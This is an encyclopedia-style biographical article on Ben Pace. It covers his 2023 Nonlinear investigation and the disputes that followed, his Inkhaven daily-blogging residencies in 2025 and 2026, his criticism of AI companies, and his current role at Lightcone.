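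"Sharing Information About Nonlinear" appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum on 7 September 2023. Pace warned at the top that he had gathered much of his information by searching for negative information, not by trying to form a balanced picture, and asked readers to allow for that. He also disclosed that he would pay Alice and Chloe $5,000 each from his own money after publication, for their courage and the time they had spent. He had not heard of either before Woods mentioned them, though he had what he called a fairly strong second-degree connection with Chloe.

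### The allegations and the reply

Nonlinear published its reply on 12 December 2023, with an appendix of about 200 pages. This table sets the main allegations beside it.

| Subject | Allegation | Nonlinear's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe's pay | A verbal agreement put her pay at the equivalent of about $75,000 a year, but she got $1,000 a month plus living costs | She had a written contract for $1,000 a month plus living and travel costs, together worth about $70,000 |
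| Alice's pay | She ran short of money, partly while waiting for payments | Nonlinear paid her on time and let her choose her own pay; one delay arose because she hadn't filed her expenses |
| Isolation | Alice and Chloe couldn't live apart from the founders, who advised them against spending time with family or local people | Alice lived or worked elsewhere for two of her four months, and both could invite friends and family |
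| Drugs | Woods asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border | Woods asked for legal medicine from a pharmacy |
| Food | When Alice was ill, nobody would fetch her vegan food | The house had vegan food, and the founders went out for more |
| Speaking out | Woods and Emerson Spartz intimidated both women into silence | Woods only warned Alice that she would answer damaging falsehoods |

Nonlinear had good evidence on several of these points. Pace had described Chloe's pay as a verbal agreement, but Nonlinear produced a contract and recordings of her job interviews. He had counted about seven staff and interns, while Nonlinear said it had employed 21 people. Some of the other disagreements are smaller than they look. Both sides accept that Chloe got $1,000 a month and her living costs. Pace had written that Nonlinear mostly hadn't withheld promised pay, and his report mentioned Nonlinear's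 denial about the food.

Pace cared most about the last row. In *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* he wrote that if the founders apologised, he could forgive much of the rest, including the group travel and the informal finances, but not silencing people who felt harmed. Nonlinear accepts that Woods warned Alice. By its own paraphrase, Woods said that if the attacks continued, she would tell her own side, and that this would end Alice's career. The founders considered this fair notice to someone who was spreading lies. Whether it was fair depends on how much of what Alice had been telling people was false, and the evidence on pay and drugs helps Nonlinear's case. However, Chloe also reported being afraid, and in March Woods had told Pace that Chloe was "fine" while urging him not to trust Alice. Several people also told Pace that Emerson Spartz had boasted of intimidating business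 opponents, though Spartz denied some of what they said about him.

### The criticism

A week after the reply, TracingWoodgrains, a law student who worked for a journalism podcast, published the most thorough outside criticism, *Effective Aspersions* (2023). It asked readers to imagine *The New York Times* investigating effective altruism as Pace had investigated Nonlinear, by collecting negative stories for six months, paying hostile sources, speaking to the accused only once, and refusing to wait for their evidence. The essay argued that rationalists would be furious at such an investigation, yet most of them had praised Pace.

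The central argument was that only five people had witnessed most of the disputed events, and Pace had talked to two of them for months but to the other three for only a few hours, with the publication date already fixed. Interviews with other people couldn't make up for that. TracingWoodgrains judged the post by its accuracy and held that a writer who is about to receive evidence against a story isn't ready to publish it. The warning at the top of the post didn't help much either, since Pace had gone on to predict that Nonlinear would probably "chew up and spit out" more young people.

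Habryka thought that such a standard would have made publication impossible, and suggested asking investigative reporters. He and TracingWoodgrains wrote an anonymised description of the case together and recorded their opposite predictions. Three journalists answered, and on balance they favoured delay, though their answers didn't settle the matter. Katie Herzog would have delayed. Jesse Singal thought it depended on how well the group could back up its denials, and that it should be able to do so fairly quickly. Helen Lewis of *The Atlantic* called the request for more time a judgement call, but said she wouldn't promise sources a date or let one push her into publishing. Herzog and Singal employed TracingWoodgrains, though neither knew which case the question was about.

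In a week, Pace could have checked the relevant messages that Greenberg found within a day and the screenshots that Woods posted in the comments soon after publication. A week might not have been enough for the rest, since Nonlinear took three months to reply in full.

TracingWoodgrains also defended the libel threat as a way of forcing someone to consider evidence, and noted that American law can hold people liable for repeating a false accusation even if they name its source. Gwern, a longtime LessWrong writer, replied angrily that rich people use such threats to ruin critics with legal costs, which an American defendant usually pays even after winning. A lawyer in the comments thought defamation suits had a worse reputation than they deserved because the public mostly hears about the absurd ones. Pace had written that he couldn't personally afford to defend a suit, and by December Nonlinear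 had not brought one.

TracingWoodgrains ended the essay by asking for a retraction and a public apology, but blamed the community more than Pace because it had ignored warnings from Greenberg and others.

### Pace's and Habryka's answers

Habryka objected that Pace had not set out to collect dirt. Pace had heard specific accusations and tried to find out whether they were true and part of a pattern. Habryka thought it was normal that Pace had not also looked for good that Nonlinear might have done to outweigh them. He had earlier defended the refusal to wait, partly because he saw the libel threat as an attempt at intimidation, and he also cited sources who wanted a fixed date so that they could prepare for retaliation. But he conceded that some criticism of the decision not to wait was valid, and that Woods's screenshots had changed his mind about one of the allegations.

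Pace had already answered the charge of bias in September, when a reader objected that he had let Alice and Chloe's fears shape the investigation. He agreed that the process had leaned against Nonlinear and said this would normally be unfair, but he thought the threat of retaliation justified it. He wrote that if Alice and Chloe's fear turned out to be essentially groundless, he had made "a fairly serious mistake".

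In *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation*, Pace also criticised the Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which handles complaints about people and organisations in EA. Four people had talked to him only on condition that he share nothing with the team. He called it an institutionalised whisper network and thought EA would probably be better off without it, because people wrongly expected it to protect them. Chana, a manager on the team, agreed that it wasn't EA's police and said that pursuing justice had never been its mission, but she denied that it rarely acted on what it heard. She said it seldom published its findings partly because, as Pace had just found, doing so takes a lot of time.

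Pace said he had no plans to investigate anyone again. He would consider doing it full-time if someone paid Lightcone about $800,000 a year, but he was going back to work on LessWrong.

### What he corrected

Pace made a few small edits soon after publication. He had written that all three founders intimidated the two women, but he removed Drew Spartz's name from that sentence because he had no reports of Spartz doing so. He also added links to Chloe's own account and to Nonlinear's reply.

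In December 2023, Pace was grateful for the primary sources in Nonlinear's reply but sceptical of its overall story. He complained that it often refuted things he hadn't written. It also put paraphrases in quotation marks beside his name. He planned to compare the reply with his own claims and acknowledge any errors, starting by investigating the two or three points that contradicted him most. If he hadn't finished by 23 December, he would wait until the new year.

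As of 1 November 2026, those were still Pace's latest comments on the EA Forum. The notices at the top of his report list no correction based on Nonlinear's evidence. He may have answered some points elsewhere, but the comparison he promised doesn't seem to have appeared. This is a real failing, since he had defended publishing early partly by offering to correct mistakes later. The report has 323 points and 323 comments on LessWrong but, unlike most posts ranked near it, no reviews, so the site's yearly Review doesn't seem to have reassessed it either.

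## 2024 to 2026: the Inkhaven residencies, views on AI companies and present role

After the Nonlinear report, Pace returned to LessWrong. In February 2025 he helped move over the contents of Arbital, the explanatory platform that Habryka had once waited for. Arbital's development had stopped years before, but people still used its reference pages on AI alignment, which became part of LessWrong's wiki.

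Pace's biggest project of these years was Inkhaven, a residency first held at Lighthaven in November 2025. Lighthaven is Lightcone's campus in the former Rose Garden Inn. *Plz Don't Kill Us* (2026), published by the AI news site Transformer, called it the rationalist community's default conference centre and clubhouse. Lightcone also holds other events there, such as LessOnline, a yearly gathering for people who write online.

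### The case for a post a day

Inkhaven is a month-long residency where each member must publish a blog post of at least 500 words every day. Anyone who misses a day has to leave without a refund, according to Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten. Pace announced the first residency in *The Inkhaven Residency* (2025), about three months before it began.

He wrote that essays by Paul Graham, Alexander and Yudkowsky had influenced how a generation thinks about start-ups, ethics and science. He thought many other people had the talent but weren't practising, except in ways designed to do well on social media. He had also seen fellowships, some lasting years, whose members published very little and would have contributed far more by blogging. He thought publishing often stops writers from deceiving themselves about how good their work would be if they released it. Inkhaven's model was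 NaNoWriMo, in which people try to write a novel in November, and one draft name was NaBloWriMo.

Pace didn't expect 30 great posts from anyone. He pointed out that not all of the more than 1,500 posts on Alexander's old blog were as good as the famous ones. A resident could write something quick and spend the rest of the day on a more ambitious essay for later.

Pace opened the announcement with Alexander's remark that new writers who blog every day nearly always get good, and that daily blogging was his "best leading indicator" of who would. This is weaker support for the residency than it looks, because people who blog daily without being told to are already unusually keen and might have become good at any pace. Pace later described his residents as nearly the opposite type, people who needed someone else to set them a deadline.

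Residents pay to attend, and the price for April 2026 was about $3,500, with some scholarships. A commenter from the funder Manifund said that most fellowships pay their members, and that start-up incubators that charge fees are much worse than those that take equity. Pace accepted that a fee selects slightly for wealth, but he thought it healthy for the people using a programme to be its customers. He said he would gladly take equity in bloggers if anything like that existed.

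About 80% of the admission decision was based on one to five samples of the applicant's best writing, whereas standing in EA had counted for a lot at the Berkeley office. Pace announced Alexander, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Gwern as advisers, and about a dozen others joined them.

### The first cohort

Pace reported in *A Statistical Analysis of Inkhaven* (2025) that all 41 participants in November 2025 published 30 posts in 30 days. He gave no total word count, but the daily minimum of 500 words comes to 615,000 words across the 1,230 posts. In one of the few small slips, a resident accidentally published only 480 words and had to post twice on a later day, as mingyuan recalled in *A tale of two Inkhavens* (2026).

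Before the residency started, people kept asking Pace to require a post only every two or three days. He answered that a typical adult types 40 words a minute, so 500 words should take twelve and a half minutes. A reader objected that typing isn't the same as writing. The residents' habits suggest the reader was right. Around the tenth day, 24 of the 35 people who had answered Pace's question had no finished post in reserve, and about a fifth of all posts so far had gone up after 11 p.m.

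Getting residents to use the advisers was harder than getting them to publish. Pace sorted everyone into feedback groups on the second day, and about half didn't go. Alexander tended to answer a draft with an essay about its structure and argument, but a third of the way through the month he had received only 13 drafts. Pace already ran a lounge with ice cream and video games for anyone who had published that day, and he now added a second, with a ball pit, for residents who had shown a draft to an adviser. At the end he counted the underuse of the advisers among his five or so biggest regrets. He also said it was a mistake to make himself a coach while running everything else.

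Thirty-six residents filled in Pace's final survey. They rated the programme about 8 out of 10 overall, according to Astral Codex Ten, but gave the format of 30 posts in 30 days an average of 6.4. Pace had expected them to leave liking the format much more than when they arrived, but on balance they didn't. Nineteen named the writing as the best thing about the month, and 16 named the people.

The second answer matters because the Berkeley office had disappointed Pace on this point. Inkhaven's residents ran workshops and games, and one led an expedition to Ursula Le Guin's childhood home. When a conference on AI consciousness occupied Lighthaven for a weekend, Pace moved the residents to a CFAR venue on the coast at Bodega Bay. Many told him the trip was like two weeks of bonding in two days.

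On day 12, Pace put the month's loss at between $50,000 and $100,000 in *8 Questions for the Future of Inkhaven* (2025), despite sponsorship from WordPress.com. Much of the loss was income Lighthaven gave up by not hosting its usual weekend conferences. He planned to look for more sponsors and fit in more conferences, and was against raising the price or cutting the staff of five coaches and one operations manager.

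### Quick posts and slow ones

A commenter on the original announcement who had tried publishing at speed predicted that daily posting would help people who had already accumulated ideas, but not people trying to develop new ones. The commenter also expected the posts to be plain in style, because poetic or narrative writing takes longer unless the writer is already very skilled. Pace was more hopeful on both counts, and offered a token bet on how many poetic or narratively surprising posts by residents would pass 100 karma on LessWrong.

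The commenter seems to have been right about ideas. In the survey, residents reported fairly strong growth in most skills except idea generation and articulation. One resident told Pace this didn't surprise him because he already had tons of ideas and had come to write them up. The evidence on style is more mixed. Several fiction writers told Pace that a story took them a few days, so they were writing non-fiction instead. But mingyuan remembered the first cohort as weirdos who published "fever dreams and depraved fiction", some of it incomprehensible.

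The daily rule more clearly hurt long essays. In *Inkhaven* (2025), one resident supported the rule but had felt pushed to split long pieces into daily posts. Another told the survey that most of their posts on sensitive subjects had gone unpublished because there was no time to be careful. In *I finished Inkhaven*, Lermen described often finishing just before the deadline, which left no time for the editing help that was one of the main reasons to be there. Lermen suggested a two-day cycle, in which one post is out for review while the writer drafts the next.

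*Inkhaven Retrospective* (2025), by a visiting writer, concedes that plenty of the posts "don't quite work yet", but argues that this is the point, because quality follows from continuing to publish. That may be true over a career, but readers that month saw the posts unfinished. A commenter under *Ruby's Inkhaven Retrospective* had found that more effort generally meant a better reception on LessWrong, although a few of the commenter's own most popular comments had taken minutes to write.

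Pace had not asked residents to post on LessWrong, partly because he wasn't sure the site was ready for another 30 posts a day. Most of them used Substack. According to *Metric-haven* (2025), LessWrong still grew from 477 posts to 749, or about nine more a day, and from 1 million words to 1.46 million. The increase came from 24 people: 21 residents, coaches and visiting writers, and three people who had copied the idea on their own. The median karma of everyone else's posts fell from 16 to 13. This could mean that the newcomers took readers' attention, but one month's figures can't rule out an ordinary dip. One reader was extremely glad when the volume went down again. Another had considered unsubscribing from several participants because their posts seemed low in quality, but approved of intense practice and hoped it would eventually make them better writers.

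None of this shows whether Inkhaven makes people better writers. A commenter on Pace's *8 Questions* suggested comparing the later writing of applicants who were narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, using a judge who didn't know which were which. Pace would learn much more from this than from a survey of people who had just spent a month together, but no such comparison seems to have appeared.

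### The second cohort

Late in the first residency, Pace considered changes to it. One was "Weekhaven", in which residents would write one essay of at least 3,500 words a week, with whole days for research and several rounds of feedback. Another was to require everyone to attend one feedback group and meet one adviser each week. He was reluctant at first to make the midnight deadline earlier, because he thought residents would lose those hours of writing. Some of them replied that they would waste less of the afternoon instead. By the end of the month he thought he would probably make the deadline earlier, to reduce exhaustion.

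He kept the daily rule for the second cohort in April 2026, and the deadline was still midnight. The improvements mingyuan noticed were a proper web portal in place of a form, a more appealing lounge and a bigger ball pit.

There were about 55 residents, but an exact count is difficult because some staff were also more or less residents. They wrote more than 1,500 posts, totalling more than 800,000 words, according to Slime Mold Time Mold's *Links for April 2026* (2026). The bloggers had advised the first cohort but were not the organisers. If both figures are close to the true totals, the average post was only about 530 words, barely above the minimum.

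This time not everyone published every day. Slime Mold Time Mold counted one person who failed to publish before midnight. henryaj's *Opinionated advice on doing Inkhaven* describes two cases. One resident submitted at 12:02 and had to leave, but the others put him in stocks, held a trial and let him back in. Another didn't post, and left overnight for personal reasons. Halfway through the month, mingyuan complained of "so many slip-ups" and of residents using language models to write their posts. mingyuan thought the first cohort had felt responsible for the project, while the second behaved as if someone were forcing them to post. The new group was older, with more parents and more people who already had friends there, and some said they didn't feel really close to anyone.

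In July 2026 the rule was borrowed by Plz Don't Kill Us, a bootcamp that aimed to get new people talking about AI risk. Nearly 60 video makers lived at Lighthaven and had to post a short video every day by 11:59 p.m. or leave. Transformer reports that the blogger Aella and Ronny Fernandez founded the bootcamp and that MIRI provided part of the money. One fellow's video on data centres and water got more than six million views, but most fellows' videos didn't become popular.

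### Views on AI companies and AI risk

Pace had already criticised OpenAI and Anthropic when the Berkeley office closed, but he was blunter in a series of LessWrong comments that seem to date from the first half of 2025. He thought Anthropic was doing "some neat alignment and control work", control being the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. But he thought no company was better at getting people who care about existential risk to sell out, by which he meant that they kept quiet, endorsed propaganda and went along with the money to be made from more capable AI. He therefore judged that Anthropic was doing more damage than OpenAI. He thought OpenAI had the same role earlier, when Anthropic's founders Dario and Daniela Amodei still worked there.

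One reader was surprised, because they had thought Anthropic was quite in sync with people worried about AI. They asked Pace to score six AI developers by the good or harm each did per dollar, with the worst at −100. Pace answered that "the numbers are all negative," though his uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude.

Anthropic justifies building advanced models by arguing that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. Pace's complaint casts doubt on whether developers who start out caring about safety will keep caring under those incentives. It doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, because a company could compromise many of its staff and still be better than whoever would have taken its place.

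Pace often used the word "propaganda", which he defined as aggressively spreading a message because it is useful to you, whether or not it is true. He gave up on one text after two sentences. He said its writer had presented a belief as based on expertise, without any argument, when the belief was very convenient for the writer both morally and financially. Pace compared this to a president who has just started a war and says that life has taught him war is inevitable.

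He also distinguished wanting power from taking responsibility for the world. He thought Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, both intended to gain global influence, and that for Altman especially the desire for power came first. He said he had a weak impression that Demis Hassabis wanted power less than the others, and that Elon Musk had historically come much closer to putting responsibility first. When someone asked whether the distinction matters if power corrupts most people whatever they intended, Pace didn't accept the premise. He named Francis Bacon, James Watt and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a nuclear alarm to be false, as people who had enormous influence and weren't corrupted.

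He had little hope that the companies would stop themselves. Thousands of their employees were making millions of dollars, and he expected them to regroup in another form if someone broke up the companies. Stopping would therefore take outside forces, though he didn't say which.

Pace was also pessimistic about the research. He saw too little progress from ten years of work on the basic theory of intelligent agents, and from about a hundredfold growth in the number of people working on alignment. He made an exception for decision theory and said he wasn't especially firm in this view. A commenter disagreed, listing further insights from the same decade and arguing that the field could be on track to solve alignment within a hundred years if the rest of technology stood still.

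As of November 2025, Pace stated on his LessWrong profile that he had signed no contracts and made no agreements "whose existence I cannot mention". OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign such agreements, which barred them from criticising the company or revealing that they had signed. Pace also recommended honesty about one's beliefs in all conversations, and "an active recklessness" about the social consequences.

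### Present role

By the end of July 2026, Pace was inclined not to run a third Inkhaven because he wanted to focus on new projects. Vishal Prasad, a blogger who had attended both residencies and the video bootcamp, went to Lightcone to object, and ten days later he was in charge of the third residency. *Inkhaven 3* (Prasad, 2026) lists Pace as Creative Director.

Prasad scheduled the residency for 10 November to 11 December 2026, with about 40 residents, ten fewer than in April. Fewer places and more applications would let him be more selective. He kept the daily post and planned daily social and literary events, because the second cohort's main complaint was isolation. He also brought in advisers from outside the rationalist community, including the film critic John Powers, because he thought rationalist bloggers paid too little attention to beautiful prose. No results had been published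 by the start of December.

Pace's position at LessWrong is less clear. His profile of November 2025 calls him an admin of the site, but LessWrong's team page, as of June 2026, lists Habryka, Ruben Bloom, Robert Mushkatblat and Arnold in the core team and Pace under the rest of Lightcone. He could still be an admin while working mostly on other Lightcone projects. The team page's entry for Pace is also out of date, since it still describes the books of 2020 and 2021 as recent. Prasad's announcement, from about August 2026, is the latest evidence of what Pace does, but it doesn't name the new projects.
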